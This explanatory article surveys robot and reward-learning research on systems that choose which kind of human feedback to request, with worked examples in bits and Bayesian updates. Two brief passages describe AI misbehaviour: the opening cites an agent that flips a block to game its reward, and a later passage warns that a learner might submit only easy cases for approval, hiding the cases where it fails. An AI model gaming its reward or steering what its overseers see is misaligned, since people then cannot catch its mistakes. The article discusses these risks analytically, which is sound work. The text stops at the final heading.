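# Letting a learning system choose the format of the feedback it asks for

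## What a learner chooses when it chooses a format

A machine-learning system that has to find out what people want can ask someone to demonstrate the task, pick the better of two attempts, or say whether some property of the task matters at all. The kind of answer the system requests is its feedback format, which researchers also call an "interaction type", "query type" or "modality". In most systems, the designers choose the format in advance, and the software decides at most which question to ask within it. A smaller body of research, most of it in robotics, covers systems that also choose the format.

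Learning systems ask for feedback because goals are hard to write down. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviour and keeps what scores well under a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how well it matches what someone wants. A small error in this rule can lead to very wrong behaviour. DeepMind (2020) describes designers who wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised that face without any stacking. DeepMind had collected about 60 such examples. Having a language model write the reward function does not reliably solve the problem. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tried this for pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and highway driving. An extremely detailed description of the goal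 often produced a reward function no closer to the intended one than no description did.

The alternative is to let the system learn the reward function from people. Developers of language models mainly do this by showing people two outputs and asking which they prefer. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point this out in their survey, *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, and argue for a wider range of formats. Roboticists already use more formats, so most of the evidence on choosing between them comes from robots, many of them simulated.

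### Choosing the question and choosing the format

Active learning means letting a learner choose the data it learns from. According to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010), the idea is that such a learner can reach greater accuracy with fewer labelled examples. It does so by posing queries, each a specific question to a person.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives a recent example of a learner that uses a single format. A simulated robot arm learns to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. It shows two trajectories, or complete movements, and the user picks one. The learner chooses only which two to show. If earlier demonstrations left it unclear how far the cup should stay from the person, the selection rule favours a pair that differ in that distance. With few queries, starting from an estimate of what the demonstrations had failed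 to cover improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8 per cent.

A format selector, the part of a system that decides which format to ask for next, has to weigh that pair of trajectories against a request for a fresh demonstration or a plain question about distance. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) explained that the learner must first find its best query of each type and then compare queries of different types. They are hard to compare because one answer may be a click and another a whole movement. More than a decade later, in *INQUIRE*, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023) wrote that there had been little work on optimising the type of interaction itself.

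### Six ways to ask about pouring

*Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) works through the case of a robot that learns to pour water from a bottle into a cup. A person guides the robot's arm through the pour five times. From these recordings, the program estimates the region where a pour may start, the movement of the hand from point to point, and the region where a pour may end. Each recording contains many points along the movement but only one start and one end, so the estimate of each region rests on five examples. When the program generated fifty new pours, some began in the permitted start region but finished outside the permitted end region. Either that end region was too narrow or the movement was wrong, and a question to the teacher could settle which.

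In a *demonstration*, the person answers by showing the desired behaviour. To request one, the robot moves to a starting position and asks, "Can you show pouring from here?"

An *approval query* asks the person to accept or reject one behaviour. The robot pours and asks, "Can I pour like this?" Cakmak and Thomaz call this a label query; other authors call it a binary reward. The query can also be about part of the skill, such as whether a pour may end in a certain position. Accepting a whole pour gives the program a new example to copy, while rejecting one gives it less information, because the fault might lie in the start, the movement or the end.

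A *feature query* is a question about whether, or how, some property of the task matters: "Does height matter at the start of pouring?"

Cakmak and Thomaz's worked sequences show how one answer changes which format is worth using next. Suppose the person confirms that a pour can start from some new position. If the learned movement from there finishes in the permitted region, the robot performs the pour and asks for approval. If it finishes somewhere the person has just ruled out, the robot has no good pour to perform, so it asks for a demonstration. Answers to feature queries also affect later questions. If the person says that height matters at the end of the pour but not at the start, the robot can test starting positions far higher or lower than any in its recordings, while keeping its tests of end positions close to the recorded heights. These sequences were illustrations, and Cakmak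 and Thomaz had not yet finished a program that chose among the formats. Their follow-up, *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, narrows the catalogue to label, demonstration and feature queries and adds an experiment on how people ask questions.

Three formats that are common elsewhere fit the same skill. In a *comparison*, also called a preference query, the person says which of two or more behaviours is better. For example, the robot pours once slowly from high up and once quickly from just above the rim, and the person picks one. In a *correction*, the person changes a behaviour that the robot proposed or began, for instance by pushing the arm lower halfway through the pour. In a *critique*, the person describes in words what was good or bad about a behaviour, such as "you tilted the bottle before it was over the cup". Some authors also use "critique" for a bare verdict of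 good or bad, which is an approval query.

Feedback formats differ in how much the learner fixes before the teacher responds. Fitzgerald and colleagues define demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and approvals by the queries the robot can make and the choices each query leaves to the teacher. The same description also fits feature queries and critiques.

| Format | What the learner fixes | What the person is free to supply |
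|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The starting position | Any pour from that position |
| Correction | One pour, complete or under way | Any change to it |
| Critique | One pour | Any remark about it |
| Comparison | Two pours | Which of them is better |
| Approval query | One pour, or one start or end position | Yes or no |
| Feature query | One property, such as height | Whether it matters, and sometimes how |

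Some formats fall between comparisons and demonstrations. In what Cakmak and Thomaz call a partial-instance query, the robot could choose a position for its hand near the cup and let the person set only the angle. But comparisons and demonstrations themselves differ greatly. Someone who thinks both pours in a comparison are bad can't say so by picking one, whereas a person giving a demonstration can do something the robot has never tried.

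### Measuring an answer in bits

A selector needs a common unit to compare a yes with a whole movement, and the usual one is the bit. A fair coin that has landed out of sight carries one bit of uncertainty because a single yes-or-no question settles it. A choice among four equally likely options, such as the suit of a playing card, carries two bits because it takes two well-chosen questions ("Is it red?" and, if so, "Is it hearts?"). A coin that lands heads nine times in ten carries only about 0.47 bits, since anyone who guesses heads will usually be right. This measure of uncertainty is called entropy. It is highest when every possibility is equally likely and zero when only one is left.

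Suppose the pouring robot has four equally likely candidate reward functions, one for each combination of whether height at the end matters and whether speed matters. Its uncertainty is two bits. A reliable answer to "Does height matter at the end of pouring?" rules out two candidates and removes one bit. A test pour that is unacceptable under only one candidate removes 0.81 bits on average, because the person's answer leaves one candidate a quarter of the time and three otherwise. A pour that is acceptable under all four removes nothing, although judging it takes the person just as much effort. A demonstration that would look different under each candidate removes both bits.

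Expected information gain is this average reduction, computed before the answer arrives. Merker and colleagues use it to pick pairs of trajectories. The learner predicts it using its current beliefs and its model of the person, so an answer can be less informative than expected.

The number of possible answers limits how much information an answer can carry. An approval or a two-way comparison yields at most one bit, while a demonstration can yield far more. How much of that information the learner receives depends on the software that interprets the answer. Metz and colleagues mention a simple way to handle spoken feedback, a sentiment classifier that turns each remark into −1, 0 or +1. With that classifier, even the most careful critique of a pour gives the learner at most 1.58 bits.

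People also make mistakes, and learners allow for this with a number, β, called the rationality parameter. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every format as a choice among options and uses β for how reliably a person picks the option with the higher reward. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and the learner should conclude nothing. As β rises, the person becomes likely to pick the better option even when it is only slightly better, and one answer can change the learner's estimate a lot. Reliability can also vary within a single answer. In the opening example of *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person showing a robot how to carry a coffee cup concentrates on keeping it upright and lets its distance from a laptop vary. The robot cannot tell from the demonstrations alone whether the laptop was unimportant or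 the person had too much to watch. The model therefore gives each feature its own β, which is close to zero where the demonstrator paid little attention.

### Who picks

The best format depends on how much feedback there will be. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how much answers in each format narrow the set of possible reward functions. With five queries per format in a small simulated environment, demonstrations narrowed the set most, since each one implies that the behaviour shown is at least as good as many alternatives. With unlimited answers, comparisons narrowed it most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops, in which the person halts the robot. Comparisons can eventually rank behaviours across the whole range, including bad ones that no good demonstrator would perform.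 The five-query result counts a demonstration and a comparison as one query each, however long each takes the person.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) also found that no single format was best across tasks when it compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. Descriptions, which score groups of similar situations, generally gave the best results, but demonstrations did better in a swimming task. Software with access to expert behaviour and the true reward generated all the feedback, so the results do not account for the trouble a real person might have in giving it.

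So the designer, the person or the learner has to choose the format, and usually the designer does. The two 2026 papers by Merker, Walker and Bobu show how much can depend on that choice. In both, the robot looks for features that the demonstrations covered poorly. In the May paper it asks for more demonstrations, while in the October paper it offers comparisons, on the grounds that people who struggled to show a feature should not have to try again. The robot did not choose the format in either paper. Other designers fix an order, typically a few demonstrations followed by comparisons.

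The person can choose the format by giving feedback unprompted, such as correcting a robot by grabbing its arm while it pours, or giving a verdict on a chatbot's answer by clicking thumbs-down. The person and the learner can also share control. Cakmak and Thomaz cite earlier user studies in which a robot's constant questions made the interaction poor, and the proposed remedy was to let the teacher decide when the robot could ask.

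Letting the learner choose the format helps if a robot that switches formats ends up with a better reward function, for the same human effort, than one that follows a sensible fixed order. The robot's choices could also drift toward feedback that checks less, giving the person fewer chances to expose a mistake.

That might happen with the pouring robot. Cakmak and Thomaz note that "Can I pour like this?" may be a better choice than requesting a demonstration when the priority is to spare the teacher effort, and that yes-or-no questions should be more frequent when the priority is to save time. Those settings are reasonable, but the robot also chooses which pours to submit for approval. If it only submits pours with the cup in the middle of the table, the person can keep answering yes without seeing the pour near the edge that spills.

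## Modelling what each kind of answer says

A format selector can compare a click with a whole movement only if it treats both as evidence about the same reward function. To do so, it needs the probability that the person would give each possible answer under each candidate reward function. Jeon and colleagues proposed the reward-rational choice model as one way to calculate these probabilities for many formats, and other researchers who combine formats have since built on it.

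### Options, behaviours and probabilities

To treat an answer as a choice among options, the designer has to specify a choice set and a grounding for each format. The choice set, C, contains the options the designer assumes the person had. When someone compares two pours, the options are those two pours. The grounding, ψ, maps each option to behaviour whose reward the learner can compute. Unlike a pour, the sentence "Don't pour from so high" has no reward of its own, so the grounding links it to the pours that obey it.

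If the true reward function is r, the person picks option c with this probability:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum Σ runs over every option c′ in C. Dividing by the sum makes the options' probabilities add up to one. When an option corresponds to several behaviours, such as every pour from below a certain height, the formula uses their average reward.

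When β is 2, an option worth one point more than another is about seven times as likely to be chosen. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula, known as Boltzmann rationality, with the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. Of all the patterns of choice that fall short of the best option by a given amount on average, the formula describes the least predictable one, so it assumes nothing else about how the person decides. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a lower β.

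Once an answer arrives, the learner applies Bayes' rule. It starts from the prior, which is the probability it gave each candidate reward function before the answer. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of that answer under that candidate. Then it rescales the products so that they add up to one, and the result is the posterior:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If β is infinite, the person never picks a worse option, so each answer rules out every candidate under which another option would score higher. Larian and colleagues compared formats in this limit.

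### The same formula for different formats

In a comparison, the person sees the whole choice set, and the grounding changes nothing because the options are already behaviours. The probability of choosing one behaviour over the other then depends only on the difference between their rewards. This special case is called the Bradley–Terry model, and developers of language models use the same formula. Adding ten points to the reward of every behaviour would leave the predictions unchanged, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that more than one reward function generally fits such data equally well unless the reward of some reference action is known.

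A demonstration is an implicit choice among all the movements the person could have made. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it, where the reward function has three weights, for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a goal. A comparison between two routes that both end at the goal can show that the person wants the robot off the rug, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstrated route gives information about all three weights, because the person could also have shown routes that missed the goal or grazed the rug. For long movements, the full set of alternatives is too large to compute with, so Larian and colleagues apply the formula to one action at a time, scoring each available action by the total reward that could still follow it.

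When someone corrects the robot by pushing its arm halfway through a movement, the choice set contains every push they could have given at that moment. The grounding has to turn the chosen push into a trajectory, which it does by smoothly bending the planned one through the new position while keeping the start and end fixed. In the rug example, corrections therefore carry no information about the goal, since every corrected route still ends there. Larian and colleagues use a simpler version with two options, the original movement and the improved one. The learner then infers less from the same push, because it ignores the other pushes the person decided against.

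Even switching the robot off has a choice set with two options, pressing the button or doing nothing. Doing nothing corresponds to the full planned movement, and pressing the button to the movement up to that moment followed by standing still for the rest of the time. If a person presses the button during a pour, the learner can infer that a half-filled cup was probably better than whatever was about to happen.

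For language, the choice set contains the sentences the person might have used, and each sentence corresponds to all the trajectories consistent with it. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with never moving, but someone who wanted the robot to stay still would more likely have said so. The formula accounts for this by comparing the chosen sentence with the alternatives. Working out which trajectories fit a sentence is a separate, hard problem.

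Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward or punish behaviour relative to what they expected. They therefore model a yes to an approval query as choosing the robot's behaviour and a no as choosing the behaviour the person had in mind. For example, someone who expected the robot to spill a lot may approve a mediocre pour.

### One update by hand

Suppose the pouring robot has three candidate reward functions. Under the first, the person cares only that the pour starts low, just above the rim. Under the second, they care only that it is slow. Under the third, they care about neither. The first two each give one point to a pour with the property the person cares about and zero to any other, while the third gives every pour zero. The robot initially treats slowness as the most likely concern.

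The system asks the person to compare a high, slow pour with a low, quick one, and the person picks the low, quick one. With β at 2, someone who cares only about height makes that choice with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. Someone who cares only about speed makes it with probability 0.12, and someone who cares about neither with probability 0.50. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.220, 0.060 and 0.125, which add up to 0.405. Dividing each product by that total gives the posterior in the fourth column below.

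| What the person cares about | Prior | Likelihood of the comparison | Posterior | Likelihood of the demonstration | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a low pour | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Only a slow pour | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

One click has changed the robot's best guess, but its uncertainty has fallen only from 1.50 to 1.41 bits because the answer contradicted its earlier estimate. With β at 5, the same click would have cut the probability of the second candidate to below one per cent.

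Now the person demonstrates a low, slow pour, and the robot assumes they could have shown any combination of high or low with slow or quick. Under each of the first two candidates, two of the four pours score a point, so the likelihood of this demonstration is 0.44. Under the third, all four pours are equally likely, so it is 0.25. The demonstration is evidence against the person caring about neither property, but unlike the comparison, it doesn't help the robot tell whether they care about height or speed.

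The last column uses the product rule, which multiplies the separate probabilities of several answers under one reward function to get their joint probability. Each answer keeps its own choice set, grounding and β, so the formats can differ. The rule is valid only if, given the reward function, one answer does not affect another. Jeon and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when the robot chooses the format, but not when the person does, because choosing to hit the off switch rather than give a correction is itself informative.

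Jeon and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They began with 1,371 candidate settings of the weights for these three factors. A designer's rough reward function, which worked in two training environments, ruled out many candidates, but some of the remaining ones produced bad movements in two other environments. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining candidate produced the right movement in all four. The case shows how the formats work together under ideal conditions, since a known reward function supplied error-free answers.

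Larian and colleagues proved that even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave several reward functions equally possible, if all the behaviours available in that environment are alike in some respect that matters in other environments.

### Where the model fits badly

With demonstrations, the learner sees what the person did but has to guess what else they could have done. Suppose the person teaching the pouring robot cannot push its arm down far enough for a low pour, and so demonstrates a high, slow one. Since only high pours were possible, someone who cares only about height would have shown the slow one half the time, as would someone who cares about neither property, so the demonstration contains no evidence about height. But a robot that assumes all four pours were possible calculates a likelihood of 0.06 for the first candidate and 0.25 for the third, and wrongly cuts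 the odds of the first against the third by a factor of four.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, using simulated demonstrations in grid worlds that contained lava. In one experiment, the simulated person took "goal" to mean the place to finish, and so considered only routes that ended there. The best of these was long and crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so it inferred a badly wrong reward function.

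When the researchers drew the person's real choice set and the robot's assumed one at random, the median loss of reward was zero for every type of mismatch they tested. The largest losses came when each set contained options missing from the other and only the robot's set included the best option. In the extreme case, the person's demonstration was the worst option in the robot's assumed set, and the robot's estimate moved toward the opposite of the true reward function. The same problem affects language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* lists complete knowledge of the available choices as a limiting assumption when learning from demonstrations, and nobody who writes an example answer has considered every other text they could have written.

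Free-form critiques are hard to fit into either part of the model. "You tilted the bottle before it was over the cup, but the speed was nice" contains a fault, its timing and some praise. Nobody can list everything else the person might have said, and the remark corresponds to no obvious set of pours. Researchers who work on language models have tried several ways around this. In *Text2Grad* (2025), a reward model writes a critique of a response and labels parts of the response as positive or negative, which ties the critique to particular parts of the behaviour. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses people's critiques to train a model that judges responses. The model earns extra reward when its own critique resembles the human one, but only if its verdict is also correct.

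Other approaches learn from verbal feedback without a numerical reward. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) describes an agent that never observes its reward and has only text feedback, along with a component it uses to interpret that text. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues for training on verbal feedback directly instead of converting it to a score. This may well preserve more of what people meant, but it does not give a format selector a likelihood for each candidate reward function, so the selector cannot measure in bits whether a critique or a comparison would be more informative.

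Feature queries fail for a different reason. Their answers are about the reward function itself. In many robot learning systems, the reward is a weighted sum of features such as height and speed. "Height matters at the end of the pour" means that height belongs in that sum, rather than describing a pour. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language corrections to specify the features and demonstrations to set their weights.

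A designer can still use Bayes' rule by skipping the grounding and assigning the likelihood directly. For instance, the designer might assume that the person answers yes with probability 0.9 if height has a weight and 0.1 if it does not. This works only if some candidate includes height, because multiplying probabilities cannot add a feature that every candidate lacks.

### Learning from several formats at once

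In 2025, Metz and colleagues experimented with six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of situations, and comparisons between two such groups. They trained a separate reward model, a neural network that predicts reward, for each kind. Descriptions avoid the problem with feature queries because the learner can compute the reward of a group of situations. In six of the tasks a simulated body learned to move, one task used a robot arm, and three involved driving. For each task, the researchers used agents at various stages of training to generate five datasets, each with 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps or 10,000 groups of situations.

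The main experiments assumed error-free answers. For comparisons and corrections, the researchers trained the model to score the better behaviour higher. For demonstrations, they trained it to score the demonstrated behaviour higher than random behaviour. This is a much weaker assumption than that of Jeon and colleagues, who treat a demonstration as a choice from all possible movements. For ratings and descriptions, the model learned to predict the score itself.

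Metz and colleagues combined the formats by averaging the six models' predictions, in one version giving more weight to the models that were more certain. The combination matched the best single format on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, but on a two-legged walker it did no better than the average single format, and sometimes worse. An earlier trial on the runner suggests one reason, which is that adding a format can make the result worse. In that trial, every pair of formats that left out corrections, the weakest format, did better than either format alone. A selector could therefore help by deciding which formats to include.

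Learned rewards that matched the true reward function more closely did not reliably produce better behaviour. In a simulated humanoid task, agents trained on learned rewards performed almost as well as the expert, even though those rewards correlated weakly with the true ones. The amount of information gained about the reward function, measured in bits, is therefore an imperfect guide to how well the trained robot will behave.

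Averaging also leaves open how much each format should count, and with one demonstration and 25 comparisons, any fixed weighting is arbitrary. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) replace hand-set weights with one likelihood per format and multiply the likelihoods, as in the product rule. They model comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula and demonstrations with the Boltzmann formula for one action at a time. For ratings, they assume that the person forms a noisy impression of the reward and that thresholds divide this impression into levels. For stops, they assume that the person becomes more likely to step in as poor actions accumulate.

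A single network, trained on all the answers together, then estimates the average reward and the uncertainty for each situation. This approximates the full Bayesian update. On small grid tasks it took about 5 seconds, compared with about 155 for a slower sampling method, and performed comparably or better. The designer still has to choose the noise assumed in each format and two weights that keep the estimates stable and consistent.

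Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL with simulated feedback on three grid worlds and three control tasks. A score of 100 means the learned reward produced behaviour as good as that from training on the true reward, and zero means random behaviour. With all four formats together, MAVRL scored between 93.5 and 100 on every task. On a grid with a cliff, it scored 100, compared with 84.1 for the best single format, stops, and 54.9 for averaging separately trained models. Maps of the learned rewards show how the formats complement one another. Demonstrations left little uncertainty along the expert's route and a lot elsewhere, ratings identified the goal, and stops marked the regions to avoid.

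In those tests, however, the combination also received more answers. On the grids it had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration, while each single format had only the answers in that format. Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second set of tests in which every combination received the same total number of answers, 256 for the lunar lander and 64 for each of the other tasks.

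| Task, equal budget | Best single format | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 70.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 74.5 | 75.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot (a jointed pendulum) | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar lander | 115.7 | 101.4 | 112.4 |

On the grids, spreading 64 answers over four formats mostly did worse than spending them on one or two well-chosen formats. The best pair was demonstrations with ratings on the first two grids and comparisons with ratings on the third. An automated search divided the budget among the formats in each combination, judging each split by how well the trained agent performed under the true reward. A learner working with real people has no such score. With all four formats available, the search could have given nearly all the answers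 to the winning pair, so it may have missed better splits. The budget also counts a demonstration and a click as one answer each.

Neither study includes a format selector. Metz and colleagues generated their datasets before training began, and Baur and colleagues set the split with a search run outside the learner. Both groups leave it to future work to let the learner request particular formats as it learns. MAVRL already produces uncertainty estimates that could guide those requests, but they have not yet been used in collecting feedback.

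## Choosing the format that should teach the most

Once each format has a likelihood, a learner can estimate how much it would learn from a question before anyone answers it. Jeon and colleagues proposed that a robot use this estimate to choose the format, requesting the kind of feedback with the highest expected information gain. The robot finds the best query in each format and asks the best of those, as in the two-step choice that Cakmak and Thomaz described.

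### Scoring a query

The expected information gain of a query q is:

Gain(q) = Σ_r P(r) · Σ_c P(c | r, q) · log₂ [ P(c | r, q) / P(c | q) ]

The sum over r covers the candidate reward functions, and P(r) is the probability the learner currently gives each one. The sum over c covers the answers the person could give. P(c | r, q) is the likelihood of answer c under r. P(c | q) is the average of those likelihoods across the candidates, weighted by P(r), so it is the learner's forecast of the answer without knowing which candidate is right.

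The fraction compares the two predictions. If every candidate assigns an answer the same probability, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the learner learns nothing from the answer. If the true reward function makes the answer twice as likely as the forecast did, the logarithm is one bit. The two sums average the logarithm over everything the learner is unsure about.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, rearrange the formula to make it easier to see which questions score highly. The gain equals the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person can give easily.

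An older rule, volume removal, depends only on the robot's uncertainty. It gives its top score to a comparison between two identical movements, because the robot cannot predict which one the person will pick. Information gain gives the same comparison a score of zero. Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 participants in two simulated tasks and 12 watching a real robot arm. In all three tasks, participants rated the questions chosen by information gain as significantly easier to answer.

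Finding the best query within each format matters because a badly chosen query can make the whole format look weak. Larian and colleagues saw this in grid worlds with lava, where a simulated teacher that knew the true reward function supplied the feedback. When the teacher picked its feedback at random, emergency stops taught more than comparisons. Stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, whereas two random routes rarely differed in whether they touched it. When the teacher chose its environments and feedback carefully, every format brought the learner close to the best possible behaviour.

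### Why the best format changes

The pouring robot has four equally likely candidates. If the person makes no mistakes, the formula gives log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2 bits, as before, for a demonstration that would look different under each candidate. A comparison that splits the candidates evenly gains 1 bit, so the robot requests the demonstration.

Demonstrations often reveal less than this because they show only what the person likes best. In a harder version of the example, two of the four candidates rank the same pour highest and differ only in which property to give up if the robot cannot achieve both.

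| What the person wants | Pour they would demonstrate | Their choice between a low, quick pour and a high, slow one |
|---|---|---|
| Low and slow, but low above all | Low, slow | Low, quick |
| Low and slow, but slow above all | Low, slow | High, slow |
| Low and quick | Low, quick | Low, quick |
| High and slow | High, slow | High, slow |

Half the time, a demonstration identifies the right candidate and provides 2 bits. The other half, it leaves two candidates and provides 1 bit, so the average is 1.5 bits. The comparison in the last column splits the candidates evenly and provides 1 bit, so the robot again requests a demonstration.

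If the person pours low and slow, two candidates remain. Both predict that a second demonstration from the same starting position would look exactly like the first, so its expected gain is 0 bits. The comparison still has an expected gain of 1 bit, which would show which candidate is right. The best format has therefore switched from a demonstration to the comparison after a single answer.

Allowing for mistakes narrows the gap but leaves the order the same. Suppose each of the two remaining candidates assigns two points to its top property and one to the other, and β is 2. The comparison is then worth only 0.47 bits, because the person would pick the wrong pour about one time in eight. The repeated demonstration rises to 0.06 bits, because the person is more likely to make a mistake on the property they care less about.

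### Demonstrations early, comparisons late

Jeon and colleagues found the same switch in an experiment with eight coloured grids, each 25 squares by 25. The reward for a route depended on the red, green and blue values of the squares it crossed, so the robot had three weights to learn. It could ask questions in four of the grids, each with ten pairs of start and goal, and the researchers kept the other four grids for testing. One version of the robot could request only demonstrations, another only comparisons, and a third could choose between them. Each version asked ten questions, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 true reward functions.

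Demonstrations ruled out many candidates at first and then stopped helping. Comparisons worked more slowly but eventually narrowed the set further. For the robot that could choose, demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were best later. It ended up losing less reward on the test grids than the robot limited to demonstrations, and it needed fewer questions than the robot limited to comparisons. Larian and colleagues found the same pattern for small and unlimited numbers of queries.

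In the experiment, the robot picked the format it estimated would leave the smallest set of candidates, rather than using the information-gain formula itself. Answers were free of error, so each one ruled out candidates. The robot judged a demonstration by the average size of the set that would remain, but a comparison by the size of the set left after the worse of its two possible answers. Because this standard is stricter for comparisons, the robot may have stayed with demonstrations longer than it would have under the formula. The two standards differ little when a comparison splits the candidates nearly in half.

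Some designers had already fixed this order by hand. DemPref, a system by Bıyık and colleagues, collects demonstrations first and then asks for comparisons. The researchers offered a proof (Theorem 2) that choosing comparisons after the demonstrations yields at least as much total information about the person's reward function as the reverse order.

The proof splits the total information into what the demonstrations provide and what the comparisons add. The robot doesn't influence the demonstrations, so they provide the same amount whenever they arrive. If the robot chooses its comparisons after the demonstrations, it can focus on whatever is still unclear, whereas earlier it might ask about something the person was going to show anyway.

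The theorem assumes that demonstrations follow the Boltzmann model, that the person gives them without steering from the robot, and that the robot chooses its comparisons by information gain. The argument holds for a single comparison. For a long series, it also requires the comparisons chosen using the demonstrations to be better in total, which choosing them one at a time does not guarantee.

Theorem 2 shows only that feedback the robot cannot steer should come before feedback it can, not that a demonstration is worth more than a comparison. The theorem does not cover a robot that chooses where each demonstration starts, since such a demonstration could also benefit from coming later. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the best order of several steerable formats may depend on how informative and how costly each one is.

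The researchers simulated four tasks with one near-perfect demonstration and 15 comparisons. Putting the demonstration first gave consistently but only slightly more accurate estimates of the reward. Leaving it out did far more harm than putting it later, especially in the first few questions.

The number of demonstrations, which the theorem does not specify, also mattered. In separate simulations, a robot that began with one demonstration and then asked ten comparison questions was as accurate as one that asked 20 to 35 without a demonstration. Starting with three demonstrations helped further in a driving task and a lunar-landing task, but did worse than starting with one in a task where a robot arm reached for a goal. Bıyık and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations in that task.

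They also tested the mixture on 15 people who trained a real robot arm, using volume removal to choose the comparisons. The participants preferred the robot trained on one demonstration and 15 comparisons over the one trained on five demonstrations. Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, so each of their extra demonstrations was probably worth less than the model assumed.

### A robot that picks among four formats

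INQUIRE, the system built by Fitzgerald and colleagues, has no fixed order. It chooses among demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and approval queries. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the program represents its uncertainty with a collection of possible weight settings, which are random at the start. For each question, it goes through the following steps:

1. The robot starts from whatever state it has been given, and the program generates a sample of movements from that state by stringing together random actions.
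2. The program calculates the reward of every movement under every weight setting. It builds the likelihoods for all four formats from this one set of numbers, which keeps the comparison between formats affordable.
3. For each format, it lists the possible queries and answers. A request for a demonstration is a single query, and any movement in the sample could be the answer. A comparison can pair any two movements. For a correction or an approval query, the robot can propose any one movement.
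4. It calculates the expected information gain of every query, keeps the best one in each format, and asks the best of those four.
5. It adds the answer to a record of all the feedback so far. It then draws a fresh set of random weight settings and adjusts each one to fit the whole record. The average of the adjusted settings is its new estimate.

INQUIRE treats a correction as a choice between the corrected movement and the original one. It interprets a yes to an approval query as a preference for the proposed movement over the rest of the sample, and a no as the reverse. It sets β to 20 for all four formats.

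Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems. In one, the robot had to recover eight hidden weights directly, without acting in an environment. In the other three, it had to control a simple mechanical system, land on the moon and arrange a pizza. Each of these three had a static version, in which all 20 questions started from the same state, and a changing version, in which each question started from a new state.

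When every format cost the same, INQUIRE made these choices:

| Problem | Weights to learn | Formats chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering weights directly (no demonstrations available) | 8 | Corrections for the first 14 to 18 queries, then comparisons |
| Mechanical system | 8 | One demonstration, then comparisons |
| Lunar landing | 4 | One demonstration, then comparisons with an occasional demonstration |
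| Pizza arrangement | 4 | One demonstration, then comparisons |

The researchers compared INQUIRE with robots that used a single format throughout and with a version of DemPref that took three demonstrations before switching to comparisons. They measured how close the learned weights came to the true ones and how well the robot then performed. Averaged over all the problems, INQUIRE did best on both measures.

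Its lead was clearest in the static versions because, as the pouring example suggests, a second demonstration from the same starting state looks much like the first, yet DemPref still collects three. In the changing versions, the demonstrator can show something new from each new state.

These results are good evidence for calculating information gain, but weaker evidence for letting the robot choose the format. On two of the four problems, INQUIRE settled on an order that a designer could have written down in advance, and it came close to doing so on the lunar landing. The DemPref baseline differed from INQUIRE in two ways at once, taking more demonstrations and choosing its comparisons by volume removal. No baseline used one demonstration followed by comparisons chosen for information gain, the obvious alternative, which might have matched INQUIRE on most of the problems.

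The problem without demonstrations is better evidence for using the selector. Few designers would have guessed that the robot should ask for corrections 14 to 18 times before its first comparison, and the right moment to switch varied from run to run.

### What the calculation leaves out

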